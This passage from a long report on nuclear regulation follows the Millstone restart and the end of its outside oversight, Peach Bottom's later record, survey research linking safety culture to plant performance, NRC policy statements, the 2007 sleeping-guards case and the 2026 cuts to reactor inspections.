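The company wanted to restart Unit 3 first because it was the largest and newest reactor. On April 7, 1998, Little Harbor told a public meeting that Millstone now passed all four tests. The company had answered all but four of Little Harbor's recommendations, though the consultants still had to evaluate 40 of the answers. They also noted that an "extraordinary level of resources" was going into the work environment. This made the result harder to interpret, because nobody could yet tell how employees would fare once the company spent less on protecting them.

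The NRC's staff relied heavily on Little Harbor but also read 18 of the concerns program's case files, attended training sessions and interviewed employees. The staff's findings agreed with the consultants', and people they spoke to in February 1998 expressed no reluctance to report problems to the company or the NRC. Callan concluded on April 24 that the company had met the order's conditions for a restart.

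A team of 14 inspectors spent two weeks in April examining how the plant was run. They judged it ready to restart overall, but found that operators had performed poorly when first heating the reactor system and that two valves were in the wrong position. They required the company to correct the operators' performance and the valve checks before the restart. The company was also finishing only 54 percent of its maintenance jobs on schedule, but the inspectors did not find that the delays had harmed safety equipment.

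The commissioners considered the treatment of employees and the plant separately. On May 1 they heard from the company, its overseers, residents and local officials about the work environment, the quality checks and the backlog of repairs. On May 19 they accepted the company's progress on all three, with conditions that included keeping Little Harbor in place. They met again on June 2 to discuss the remaining issues, including the outside check of the design.

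Between the two meetings, the commissioners had to deal with a petition from the Citizens Awareness Network about a company document called Focus 98, in which managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics". Managers at the plant had punished critics for years, so employees could easily take the phrase as advice on how to treat critics. The commissioners asked the NRC staff to assess the document and scheduled a closed briefing for May 29. The day before the briefing, Callan recommended the restart and wrote that nothing since May 1 had cast doubt on his staff's views of the work environment.

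Another group, the Citizens Regulatory Commission, tried to contest two changes to Unit 3's licence. The company had determined that the equipment would work without the changes, so the NRC did not have to approve them before the restart, and the group's petitions could not delay the restart. A licensing board later refused to let the group intervene in one case, and the commissioners upheld the refusal. As in Pennsylvania ten years earlier, opponents could challenge a licence amendment but not the broader judgement that the company was fit to run the plant.

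All four commissioners voted for the restart, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998). Hoyle, the Commission's secretary, sent the decision to the staff on June 15 in *Staff Requirements* (1998). Unit 3 would return to Category 2, and Callan could let it start once the staff had verified the last technical items. The commissioners wanted another team to inspect the company within a year to check its system for correcting faults, because only a longer record could show whether the system would last. They also wanted Little Harbor's oversight to end "as soon as feasible".

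Callan gave his approval on June 29, and Unit 3 restarted in July 1998, more than two years after its owner had shut it.

### What the shutdown cost

On December 10, 1997, the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for violations at all three reactors, including 33 the agency had identified at Unit 3 in 1996. The fine was well above the $1.25 million the NRC had proposed for Peach Bottom, but small compared with the cost of keeping the reactors shut. Christianity Today put the cost of replacing Unit 1's electricity at $500,000 a day. At that rate, replacing Unit 3's electricity for the 27 months it was down would have cost more than $400 million, and Unit 3 was the larger reactor. This rough estimate covers only one reactor and leaves out repairs.

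Unit 1, where the dispute over spent fuel had begun, never ran again. The NRC had not revoked its licence, but the company would have had to put the reactor through the same checks as the newer ones before earning any money from it, and decided on economic grounds to decommission it. For an old plant, restart conditions can therefore have much the same result as a permanent closure.

### Ending the oversight

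In January 1999 Travers recommended that the Commission close the October 1996 order. Little Harbor had sharply reduced its role since the restart, and NRC staff thought the company had kept up its improvements in that time. Employees continued to raise concerns, but few were significant for safety. Travers admitted that there was "still some fragility" in the programs. The company was reorganizing its management, and the NRC had not finished its enforcement case over the two valve contractors. The staff did not expect to issue the result until after the commissioners had decided whether to end the oversight.

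The company offered to keep Little Harbor for occasional reviews, which meant dropping the 12-month ban on further work. NRC staff had no objection. They considered the consultants suitably critical, and several residents wanted them to stay, which suggests that Little Harbor had earned some trust outside the company. Still, the ban was supposed to keep the consultants from hoping for future business. Two months before the offer, they had said they would support the NRC if it decided that their oversight was no longer needed. There is no sign that the prospect of more work influenced their judgement, but the next overseer with such a contract would know that the NRC might waive the ban.

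The Commission voted to close the order on March 9, 1999. Four commissioners agreed, and Chairman Jackson disapproved in part. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) gives their reasons. Jackson accepted that the company had improved, but objected that the staff partly justified ending compulsory oversight by citing outside reviews that the company would now carry out voluntarily. She wanted to make those reviews binding, through a revised order or a change to the licence, until the reorganization was over and the NRC had decided about Unit 2.

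Commissioner Greta Dicus thought the company had earned the chance to show its commitment without an order. Commissioner Merrifield, with McGaffigan's support, wanted the letter closing the order to confirm that the company intended to keep the outside reviews going until the "fragility" was gone. Commissioner Diaz supported keeping Little Harbor for a set period, partly so that employees would have another place to take their concerns.

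Jackson had the better argument about the reviews. If the staff needed the reviews in order to be confident in the company, the NRC had good reason to make sure they happened. Dicus's point also has some merit, because a company under a permanent order never has to show what it would do voluntarily. The majority left the reviews to the company but asked NRC staff for a plan to keep inspecting the work environment.

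Jackson had wanted to wait for the decision on Unit 2, which came seven weeks after the commissioners lifted the order. They approved the staff's paper on that reactor's recovery in April 1999, according to the NRC's *Commission voting record on SECY-99-109 re recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (1999).

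## After the restarts: whether the changes lasted and whether safety culture can be measured

Peach Bottom improved slowly after 1989 and had the NRC's best grades in most areas by 1997. Millstone ran well enough to attract a buyer in 2000, but a year after the first of its reactors restarted, the consultants who had overseen its treatment of employees still considered the improvement fragile. It is unclear from either plant's record how much the halt itself achieved, because American reactors in general ran better over the same years.

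### Peach Bottom after the order

The NRC's SALP grades, which ran from 1 (best) to 3, are the fullest record. The table below draws on the agency's 1988 SALP report and its reports of 1990 and 1991.

| Period | Operations | Radiation protection | Maintenance | Emergency preparedness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1986 to May 1987 | Unacceptable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| June 1987 to July 1988 (both reactors shut) | 2 | 2 | 2, improving | 2 | 3 |
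| August 1988 to June 1989 | 2, improving | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2, improving |
| July 1989 to May 1990 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| June 1990 to August 1991 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows the risk of relying on such grades. In the period when the NRC shut the plant, it gave four other areas a 2, which meant that management's attention to them was good, so an average of the grades would have hidden the problem. The 2 for operations during the halt is also weaker evidence than it looks, because inspectors could watch the crews only in a simulator or beside shut reactors.

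Once the reactors were running, the crews dealt well with sudden upsets but were less careful with routine work. In one case, a valve in the wrong position affected an emergency cooling water system, and four shifts in a row failed to notice it on the control panel. During Unit 3's startup, operators put control rods in the wrong position several times. The company's largest fine before the shutdown had been for a similar error. The NRC concluded in 1990 that some staff had not accepted management's approach. It repeated this conclusion in 1991, more than four years after the shutdown order, and found no consistent trend in the plant's performance.

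Commissioner Curtiss had worried in 1989 that the new shift managers would soon move to other jobs. Three had done so by May 1990, but the company then promoted two former shift managers to run the operations department, so it kept their experience. The company also raised the number of reactor operators on each crew from three to four, as planned.

Peach Bottom's two reactors had eight unplanned shutdowns between July 1989 and May 1990. The NRC traced three mainly to staff mistakes and five to equipment. That period is a poor baseline for judging the reforms, because equipment left idle for more than two years may well fail when it returns to use. But Three Mile Island Alert, citing NRC inspection reports, also lists three later shutdowns in about two weeks in the summer of 1993, one of them after workers found three of four pumps for removing residual heat inoperable.

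By July 1997 Peach Bottom's record was much better. NRC (1997), a press release on the latest grades, gives the plant a 1 in operations, maintenance and plant support, the same as in the previous period. Inspectors found that the company had effectively reduced operators' lapses of attention. Engineering received a 2, partly because some procedures and tests did not match the plant's design basis, a problem that had been one of Millstone's main faults.

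That is nearly the end of the series. According to NRC (1999), the agency had by then suspended SALP while it developed a new system. INPO's later ratings are confidential.

Output gives a rougher picture of later years. Peach Bottom produced about 95 percent of its potential output in 2017, compared with about 77 percent over its lifetime. NukeWorker, an industry website, ranks Unit 3 second among 93 American reactors on an unofficial index, with few days lost to forced outages. The ranking probably reflects later operation, because a reactor shut by order for more than two years would be unlikely to rank so high if the index counted that period. High output also doesn't rule out lapses elsewhere in a plant. Security guards at Peach Bottom slept on duty in 2007.

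### Millstone after the overseers left

After the Commission ended compulsory oversight in March 1999, Little Harbor stayed on as a voluntary consultant and assessed the plant again. It reported in July that some areas had improved while others had slipped, and that the company wanted "to return to normalcy a bit sooner than circumstances at the site warranted". The company carried out the review without an order, as the majority of commissioners had expected, but the findings support Chairman Jackson's view that the Commission was ending its order early.

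Northeast then went through two large rounds of reorganization and job cuts. Managers worried that workers facing dismissal would file safety complaints and then call their dismissal retaliation. Some described a "reverse chilling effect", in which they were afraid to discipline anyone who had raised a concern. Others said they could still discipline such workers. A program that protects employees can therefore create this problem if managers do not trust it either.

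Northeast sold the station to Dominion Resources in August 2000 for $1.3 billion. The Day describes mostly quiet years after that, until a series of problems in about 2014. Both reactors shut down unexpectedly, and NRC inspectors concluded that operators had missed steps that could have prevented the shutdowns. The NRC also cited the plant for failing to promptly identify and correct problems with a feedwater pump. Dominion's own review found no common cause and no sign that the safety culture had deteriorated. An internal review is not strong evidence, since Millstone's earlier owner had given similar reassurances in 1992. However, these faults were far less serious than those of the 1990s.

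Millstone's later record cannot be credited to the halt alone, because the plant also changed owners, to Dominion. Hausman (2011), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, notes that utilities had sold about half of US commercial reactors to independent power producers in the previous 15 years, and that earlier research had found dramatic increases in output at those plants. Most of them had never been through a halt like Millstone's. Peach Bottom has changed hands too. To isolate the effect of a halt, researchers would need to compare each plant with similar troubled plants that the NRC had allowed to keep running, and even then two cases would be too few.

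Around the time of the halts, both companies also replaced their senior managers, spent heavily and came under close inspection. A regulator might have obtained some of the same improvement without a halt, though milder measures had already failed at Peach Bottom.

### Mistrust or cost-cutting at Millstone

Researchers who studied Millstone disagree about what the recovery had to repair. *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, emphasizes broken trust. John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka, who wrote it while at MIT's business school, conducted 18 interviews with key people at the company, the NRC and an industry lobbying group. Carroll also had unusually good access to meetings and internal documents because he served from 1996 to 2000 on a team advising the trustees' nuclear committee. However, this meant he was studying a recovery on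 which he had advised, and the interviews did not cover a representative sample of the workforce.

Managers found it hard to see their actions as employees did. Kenyon, the new nuclear chief, asked his vice presidents and directors to grade one another from A to D. In his third week he fired two of the three vice presidents and demoted the third. He wanted to signal a new start. But one of the people he removed had led the group that audited the plant, and some employees took his removal as an attack on independent checking.

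The case of the two valve contractors was more serious. Their own managers, with approval from several layers of Millstone management, had fired them after they questioned whether their group's work was adequate. Kenyon at first supported the decision. The head of the employee concerns program persuaded him to reverse it, and his investigators later found the dismissals unjustified. Mike Brothers, the vice president then in charge of improving the work environment, admitted that until this case he had not believed anyone would harass a person for raising a safety concern. His disbelief helps explain why employees had doubted the program.

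Carroll and Hatakenaka also found that fear was only part of the mistrust. Some employees kept quiet because they did not expect managers to do anything useful, and others were still angry about the past. Prohibiting retaliation may therefore not be enough to get employees to speak up if they think the company can't fix what they report.

In *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal of Yale's School of Management argue that in the mid-1980s the company adopted a low-cost strategy then fashionable among management consultants, and pursued it for a decade despite strong resistance from employees, regulators and the public. The strategy achieved many of its intended savings, but lower spending on the reactors raised the risk of long outages and, eventually, of a regulatory shutdown. In their later book, based on ten years of the company's performance,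 they ask whether executives took that risk because their pay depended on containing costs. They treat the events of 1996 as the regulatory shutdown that the strategy had risked, although Northeast had shut down the reactors itself before the NRC took control of the restart.

Kenyon rejected the financial explanation. He told Nuclear Engineering International that Millstone's resources had been in line with the rest of the industry, but the company had used them inefficiently. He had not made the earlier cuts, so he had no personal reason to defend them, though he was still speaking for the company. Much of MacAvoy and Rosenthal's argument could still be right even if he was correct, because a plant with an ordinary budget can still put off expensive repairs.

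The two accounts overlap. Carroll and Hatakenaka also trace the decline partly to the cost of building Unit 3 and to a consultant's prediction that the company would have to compete on price. Backlogs of maintenance and engineering work then grew, and employees complained that managers would not listen. Cost-cutting could have produced the mistrust, because a manager under pressure to save money has a reason to resent an engineer who finds an expensive fault.

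Once the problem existed, however, spending money was not enough to remove it. Recovering the design records for Units 2 and 3 took about 300 people at each reactor two years and cost more than $500 million. During that recovery, managers still approved firing the two contractors. The NRC's 1996 orders dealt with the engineering and the treatment of employees, but left budgets and executive pay to the company. If MacAvoy and Rosenthal are right, the orders repaired the damage without changing the incentives that had caused it.

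### What a survey of 63 plants found

The Millstone studies explain one company in detail but cannot show whether safety culture predicts performance elsewhere. The broadest American test is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). Two of its authors worked for the NRC and one for INPO, which owned the survey data.

In the summer of 2010, they invited 6,333 people, about 100 chosen at random from each plant. Almost half responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 at each of 63 sites. Those sites made up 97 percent of the country's operating nuclear plants.

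Respondents rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers cut the original 110 statements to 60 and grouped these into nine factors. These included management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and a questioning attitude, which meant that staff promptly identify and report problems. People at the same plant gave similar enough answers that the researchers could use an average score for each site.

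They then compared each site's score with its performance in 2010 and in 2011. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and -1 means that one falls at a constant rate as the other rises. Here, a negative correlation means that plants with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems.

| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
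|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | -0.37* | -0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC | -0.21 | -0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | -0.36* | -0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | -0.27* | -0.45* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | -0.11 | -0.31* |
| Level of NRC oversight | -0.23 | -0.30* |
| Accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | -0.25 |

An asterisk marks a correlation that would be unlikely if the two measures were unrelated. The researchers calculated 220 correlations between survey scores and performance, so about 11 could have an asterisk by chance. Many more than that have one, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

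The relationship is still modest. Where the overall survey score correlated significantly with a measure of performance, it accounted for about 7 to 20 percent of the variation in that measure (the square of the correlation). Earlier research had found relationships of similar strength in other industries. The survey score may help an inspector decide which plants to visit first, but the relationship is much too weak to establish that a particular plant is unsafe.

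The strongest correlation was between a questioning attitude and allegations to the NRC, at -0.41 in 2010 and -0.48 in 2011. This fits Millstone's history. The 63 sites averaged about six allegations in 2010, and the most at any site was 66. Millstone had 74 in 1997.

Morrow and colleagues found that the nine factors together accounted for 52 percent of the variation in allegations in 2010. Nine factors will match some of the variation among 63 plants by chance, and a standard correction for this reduces the figure to 43 percent. For unplanned scrams in 2011, the same correction reduces the figure from 20 percent to 6 percent, so the survey was of little use for forecasting which plants would have emergency shutdowns the following year.

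### Why the direction of cause is open

The natural explanation is that careless habits lead to faults, but poor performance could also lower the survey scores. Workers know when their plant has had a bad year, and if a reactor has just had several scrams, they may rate its managers more harshly. The 2010 figures covered the whole calendar year, including months before anyone answered the survey.

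Comparing the survey with results from 2011 helps only a little in establishing cause, because a plant with old equipment or weak managers one year often still has them the next. Another factor, such as a tight budget, could also damage both morale and equipment. Morrow and colleagues wrote that one survey could not establish cause and recommended repeating it over several years.

Some of their performance measures also depended on judgements about culture. When NRC inspectors find a fault, they may label it with an underlying weakness, such as poor decision-making. Plants with lower survey scores received more of these labels in 2010. This helps check whether workers and inspectors see the same problems, but it is not independent proof that culture affects safety.

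Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory had faced the same difficulty in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006). They ran their analysis in both directions because they thought a poor work environment could cause human error and that such error could also be a sign of a poor environment.

Later writers have not always been this cautious. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite Morrow's study, among others, as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. But Morrow and colleagues compared different plants at one time and did not observe any plant's culture improving. A review of research for the NRC called for more attention to how organizations create and maintain a safety culture. A regulator would need to know this to tell a halted company what to change.

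Researchers have since examined the same relationship in a peer-reviewed study of American nuclear waste cleanup. EFCOG (2023), a group of Department of Energy contractors, published a guide to the study for readers without research training. According to the guide, the contractors' safety culture specialists came from fields as different as social science, industrial hygiene and human resources. Two specialists could therefore bring quite different skills to the same plant, which makes consistent assessments harder.

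### Whether anyone can see a poor culture before a failure

Sceptics object that people diagnose a bad safety culture only after something has gone wrong. Alexander (2004), in *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*, observes that safety culture often comes up after incidents. Morrow and colleagues list five disasters that investigators blamed on poor safety culture, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Investigators who study only failures cannot tell how many organizations with the same habits avoided failure. They also know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were.

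Peach Bottom partly counters this objection, because INPO gave the plant its lowest rating more than a year before anyone reported the sleeping operators. But INPO then raised the rating while the sleeping continued, so it was right about the organization in general but wrong to see improvement.

Specific behaviour is easier to check than shared values. An inspector can see whether an operator is awake, whether a crew follows a procedure, or how long a reported fault goes uncorrected. At Millstone, investigators could compare the dates of an employee's complaint and a bad evaluation. Some research supports concentrating on such evidence. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which the safety behaviour of a work group's members predicted the group's accidents the following year, but the group's view of safety did not.

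The NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* describes how the agency changed its inspections after the corrosion at Davis-Besse to help inspectors detect weaknesses in culture earlier. Inspectors still have to see ordinary conduct, which is hard at 3 a.m. and harder when employees are afraid to talk. Such fear may explain why the NRC's interviews at Millstone in 1995 were so reassuring.

Surveys can reach more people, but they have a similar weakness. Responses to the statements about personal responsibility in Morrow's survey averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relationship to performance. Almost everyone says that safety is part of their job, and Peach Bottom's operators might well have said so. Morrow and colleagues also warned that there is no established score below which a culture counts as unhealthy. A regulator that halted a plant for scoring 5.2 when the average was 5.6 would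 have no scientific basis for that cutoff.

Managers can still use a low score to decide where to ask questions. Carroll, in *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, describes a case in which such an inquiry found poor communication between levels of the hierarchy and supervisors who lacked the resources for their growing duties. Managers took steps to address both problems, which they could do without agreeing on a definition of culture. They kept the surveys to use again when another problem arose.

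## From 1989 to 2026: how the regulator has dealt with safety culture since

The NRC has never written a regulation requiring reactor owners to have a good safety culture. Between 1989 and 2011 it published three unenforceable policy statements, and from 2006 its inspectors looked for signs of a poor culture behind the faults they found. It can still shut a plant because of how the owner runs it, but it appears not to have done so since Peach Bottom. In 2026 it cut its routine inspections by more than a third and stopped requiring its regular check on whether employees feel free to speak up.

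### The statements of 1989 and 1996

The NRC published its first statement on January 24, 1989, while Peach Bottom was still shut. The statement described how the NRC expected utility managers and licensed operators to run a plant and covered everyone whose work affects a plant's safety, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011).

The second policy statement came out on May 14, 1996, when all three Millstone reactors were shut down. It applied to every organization the NRC licenses, including hospitals and fuel factories, and to their contractors. The NRC expected them to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which managers also review concerns promptly, rank them by importance to safety and tell employees the outcome.

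The NRC uses policy statements to guide its own staff and tell companies what it expects, but the statements do not bind companies. An inspector who found a frightened workforce in 1996 could therefore cite the owner only with evidence that it had broken a rule, such as the ban on retaliation or the requirement to find and correct faults.

The NRC relied on the Atomic Energy Act when it made this expectation binding at Millstone in October 1996. A regulator with such a broad statute can therefore act on a company's culture without a rule about culture, but it has no standard that applies to every plant, so it needs a special order for each one.

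### The oversight process of 2000 and the changes after Davis-Besse

By the mid-1990s, reactor owners were complaining that the NRC's detailed requirements distracted them from significant safety issues. Members of Congress who oversaw the agency then demanded more objective criteria, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), an energy policy group. The NRC dropped the SALP grades and the watch list, and started the Reactor Oversight Process on April 1, 2000. NRC staff later wrote in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that people had seen SALP as inconsistent and highly subjective.

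The new process divides safety into seven "cornerstones", such as preventing events that disrupt the plant and protecting it from sabotage. Inspectors grade the faults they record by colour, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red. The NRC then uses a chart called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to watch the plant. It treats management and culture as "cross-cutting" issues that can affect any of the seven cornerstones, rather than as cornerstones themselves.

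This made the grades less dependent on an inspector's opinion of the managers, but a plant with poor safety practices could appear safe until something failed. Lochbaum writes that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse the safest plant in its region, if not the country, before workers found the corrosion there in 2002.

The NRC changed its inspections in two steps, according to the revision history of its *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026). In September 2003 it told inspectors to look more closely at problems that a plant had left unsolved for years. In June 2006 it added safety culture to the inspections, as the commissioners had asked two years earlier, and divided it into 13 components.

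Since then, inspectors who find a fault have also asked whether a weakness in safety culture contributed to it. For example, if workers knew about a leaking valve and did not report it, the inspector can link the leak to poor identification of problems. If the same weakness recurs, the NRC can call it a "cross-cutting issue" in its assessment of the plant and track the company's progress in correcting it. The company must fix the leak, but the NRC imposes no separate penalty for the cross-cutting issue.

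### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom, 2007

Twenty years after the shutdown order, the NRC again heard that people at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. Lochbaum, who thinks the agency was far too lenient, describes the episode in detail.

On March 27, 2007, the NRC received allegations that a security contractor's guards routinely slept in the plant's "ready room", where armed guards wait to respond to intruders while colleagues elsewhere watch the cameras and sensors. According to the allegations, managers at both the contractor and Exelon, the plant's owner, knew about it.

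In 1987 the NRC put inspectors in the control room the day after it received the report. This time it wrote to Exelon on April 30 to ask whether the guards were inattentive. Exelon replied on May 30 that the guards were properly attentive and that it was adding radio checks and visits to their posts.

In mid-June a guard told the security managers that he had videotaped colleagues asleep. Later that month they told him to stop filming. NRC inspectors checked on August 22 and found the guards attentive. On September 10 the New York television station WCBS broadcast his videos, which showed guards sleeping on June 9, ten days after Exelon's reassurance, and again on June 20 and August 10. A week after the broadcast, the guard had been suspended because of "trustworthiness concerns".

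The NRC's investigators concluded that the plant's security had adequately protected the public at all times. They also found that the guards' inattention had weakened parts of the defence, and that supervisors had not promptly identified and dealt with it. In December the NRC asked other reactor owners how they kept their guards alert. On February 12, 2008, it gave Exelon a White finding, the second least serious of four grades. It did not fine the company or the guards, and it let both reactors keep running.

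Lochbaum argues that the two cases were the same, because in both, people regularly slept on duty and managers knowingly tolerated it. He concludes that the NRC must have overreacted in 1987 or underreacted in 2007.

However, operators control the reactor, whereas the guards in the ready room are one layer of a defence that also has cameras, sensors and people watching them. A shutdown also suits a problem with operators better than one with guards, because it removes the operators' most dangerous task but leaves fuel in the reactor that guards must protect. A company can also replace its guards without stopping the plant. In 1987 the NRC could point to six fines and two failed improvement programs, and Lochbaum does not describe a comparable record for Exelon.

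The difference in risk is smaller than it first appears. Automatic systems backed up the sleeping operators too, and nobody was hurt in either case. An attack can also be timed deliberately, unlike a pump failure.

Lochbaum's conclusion that one response must have been wrong therefore goes too far, but a White finding still looks lenient. The sleeping continued after Exelon had told the NRC in writing that there was no problem, and managers who learned of the videos told the guard to stop making them. The NRC could have fined Exelon, or ordered an outside check like the one at Millstone, without shutting down either reactor.

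### Why the 2011 statement is not a rule

In February 2008, the month of the White finding, the commissioners told their staff to extend the policy on safety culture to security and to every kind of licensee. The resulting policy statement took effect on June 14, 2011. The NRC cites guards sleeping in a ready room as the most visible of several security failures, and attributes most of the weaknesses in those cases to causes such as poor management oversight, complacency and barriers to raising concerns.

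The NRC wanted wide agreement on what a good safety culture was. At a workshop in February 2010, a panel that included reactor owners, INPO, medical and industrial users of radioactive material and members of the public agreed on a definition and eight traits. The traits included leaders who show a commitment to safety, prompt correction of problems and freedom to raise concerns. NRC staff added a ninth, a questioning attitude, to address complacency, after an INPO study found strong support for it among plant workers.

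The statement sets out what the NRC expects of companies but gives inspectors little to use. The traits "were not developed to be used for inspection purposes", and the NRC says it will not monitor values, which it leaves to each company. It will monitor performance, which may point to a problem with the culture.

Some commenters on the drafts wanted something stronger than a policy statement. One called a policy statement "largely inadequate" for setting broad standards of performance, and others asked how the NRC would enforce it. With a rule, inspectors would have had a requirement to cite, and companies would have known in advance what could lead to enforcement action. A rule could also have bound the states that regulate some users of radioactive material themselves, which do not have to follow an NRC policy statement.

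The NRC replied that a rule remained possible but that a policy statement was a better way to engage the people it regulates. It also pointed out that a doctor who treats patients with radioactive material and the owner of a large reactor would need to do very different things to comply.

That argument is weaker for reactors alone, since the NRC could have written a rule just for them. The harder problem is that a rule needs a test to tell compliance from a breach, and no survey yet provides one. The NRC could have required surveys and training instead, but a company can do both without changing how its managers treat an engineer who brings bad news.

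The Commission itself expressed concern, when it approved the policy statement in March 2011, about the "lack of specificity" in how the staff would put the policy into practice.

### Letters and orders short of a shutdown

The NRC has several options between labelling a fault and halting a reactor. If allegations or interviews suggest that employees are afraid to raise concerns, it can send the owner a letter about a "chilled" work environment, and the owner then has to explain what it will do. The NRC can also issue an order, often a confirmatory one like the Millstone order of August 1996.

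Lochbaum collected these cases from the two decades after Millstone:

| Plant | Sign of trouble | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| Zion, Illinois, 1997 | 27 allegations by July, 15 of them about harassment or discrimination against workers who raised concerns | Asked to meet the owner |
| South Texas Project, 1998 | A supervisor retaliated against four workers | Ordered regular assessments of the culture and a say for employees in supervisors' appraisals |
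| Salem and Hope Creek, New Jersey, 2004 | Reactors running with safety equipment known to be impaired | Sent a letter and held two meetings |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania, 2009 | A sharp rise in allegations | Sent a letter and held a meeting |
| San Onofre, California, 2010 | Nearly a quarter of the workers interviewed expected retaliation if they went to the NRC | Sent a letter and held two meetings |
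| Palisades, Michigan, 2013 to 2014 | A manager let unqualified people hold security posts | Ordered changes, including five steps to improve the security department's culture |
| Watts Bar, Tennessee, 2016 | Control room operators said that schedules were driving decisions | Sent a letter |

San Onofre shows how the NRC can use a letter to put pressure on a company without having to argue that its reactors are unsafe to run. The NRC wrote to the plant's owner in March 2010, after a significant increase in allegations from several departments. By September the owner had drawn up a plan with 33 steps. In December it showed the NRC measurements of its progress, such as how quickly and how well it was correcting faults.

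Lochbaum is usually critical of the NRC, but he judged these interventions successful and lasting. He found that later safety problems at several of the plants came from poor maintenance or faulty equipment rather than poor safety culture. It was too early to judge the result at Watts Bar, since he published his report less than a year after the NRC's letter. He also noted that the owners had all the information the NRC had, and more, but did not act until the agency intervened.

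He was less impressed with the NRC's own culture. In a 2012 survey, 39 percent of its staff did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal. The surveys at the plants asked different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. But inspectors who are afraid to report bad news are a weak check on a company whose employees share that fear.

None of the seven cases in the table led to a shutdown order. Zion's owner chose to close both reactors permanently in 1998 when it faced a long list of unresolved safety problems. The Davis-Besse reactor was already shut down when workers found the corrosion, and the NRC used its control over the restart to make the owner pay for yearly outside assessments of the plant's culture.

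Peach Bottom therefore appears to be the only nuclear plant since 1987 that the NRC has ordered to shut down mainly because of organizational failure. Lochbaum's list ends in 2016 and is not a complete record of the agency's orders, so there may be exceptions.

Shutdown orders over safety culture may be rare for several reasons. Early letters may have kept some plants from getting as bad as Peach Bottom. Other plants shut down for their own reasons, as Millstone did, so the NRC only had to withhold its consent to a restart. The NRC may also have become more reluctant to halt a running plant, and the guards case is consistent with that.

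### The overhaul of 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to find ways to make its inspections more efficient. President Trump issued an executive order in May 2025 to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactor owners. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed the largest change to the oversight process since it began, and the Commission approved it on March 25.

The NRC staff's plan cut routine inspections at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. It cut security inspections by 48 percent, and the group of inspections that includes checks on how well a company finds and fixes its own problems by 49 percent.

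NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "reflect the high levels of industry safety performance", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). His staff had good evidence of improvement, since events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. But these figures count events and equipment failures, so a crew asleep on shift would not affect them unless something went wrong. The staff also acknowledged that fewer inspections could delay the discovery of early signs of decline.

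#### The check on the work environment

Before the overhaul, a team of four inspectors examined each company's handling of problems every two years. The staff wanted to end these regular visits and give the work to the resident inspectors. They had reviewed ten years of results and counted 12 White findings under this procedure, none of which came from a team visit.

The commissioners kept the team but cut it to two people and its visits to one every three years, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy. The commissioners also narrowed the visit from four subjects to one, the company's program for correcting faults. Whether employees feel free to speak became one of several subjects inspectors can choose for an extra review.

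The procedure that took effect on September 1, 2026, is inconsistent. One of its stated aims is to confirm that companies have a safety-conscious work environment, but the NRC says only that inspectors "may" evaluate that environment.

Inspectors who do so have much better guidance than the team that was reassured by its interviews at Millstone in 1995. They should speak mostly to people who are not supervisors, include long-term contractors and compare the answers with the company's own surveys. They ask whether employees know of anyone who suffered for raising a concern. The procedure's warning signs include allegations that rise to twice the industry average in a year or stay above three times the average for two years. If inspectors learn that employees are afraid, they should tell their regional managers, who can approve a closer inspection.

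At least two resident inspectors will also remain at every operating plant. They see ordinary work each day, and employees can approach them. But Peach Bottom had resident inspectors too, and the NRC still learned from outsiders what was happening on the night shift.

#### Fewer recorded faults

The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a fault. Under the staff's proposal, inspectors will generally record a fault only if it had an actual effect, such as leaving a safety system unable to work. If it only reduced a safety margin, they will treat it as minor. The company must still correct it, but inspectors will usually leave it out of the public inspection report. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the NRC expects fewer findings of very low significance.

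Inspectors attach their cultural labels to the faults they record, so with fewer recorded faults, a pattern of careless habits will be harder to see. The staff conceded that the change might affect cross-cutting issues, and the official who reviewed the paper for the NRC's Region III formally declined to agree to it. The change does reduce the influence of individual inspectors' judgement, which had varied between regions. But at Millstone, a great many small discrepancies were part of the evidence that something was wrong with the company.

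A decision in January had a similar effect. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, the Commission agreed that several White findings together would no longer move a plant into the next column of the Action Matrix, where oversight is stricter. The 1987 shutdown order depended on this kind of accumulation of moderate failures. The NRC could still cite a company's whole record in an order, but its routine assessments will give less warning that the record is getting worse.

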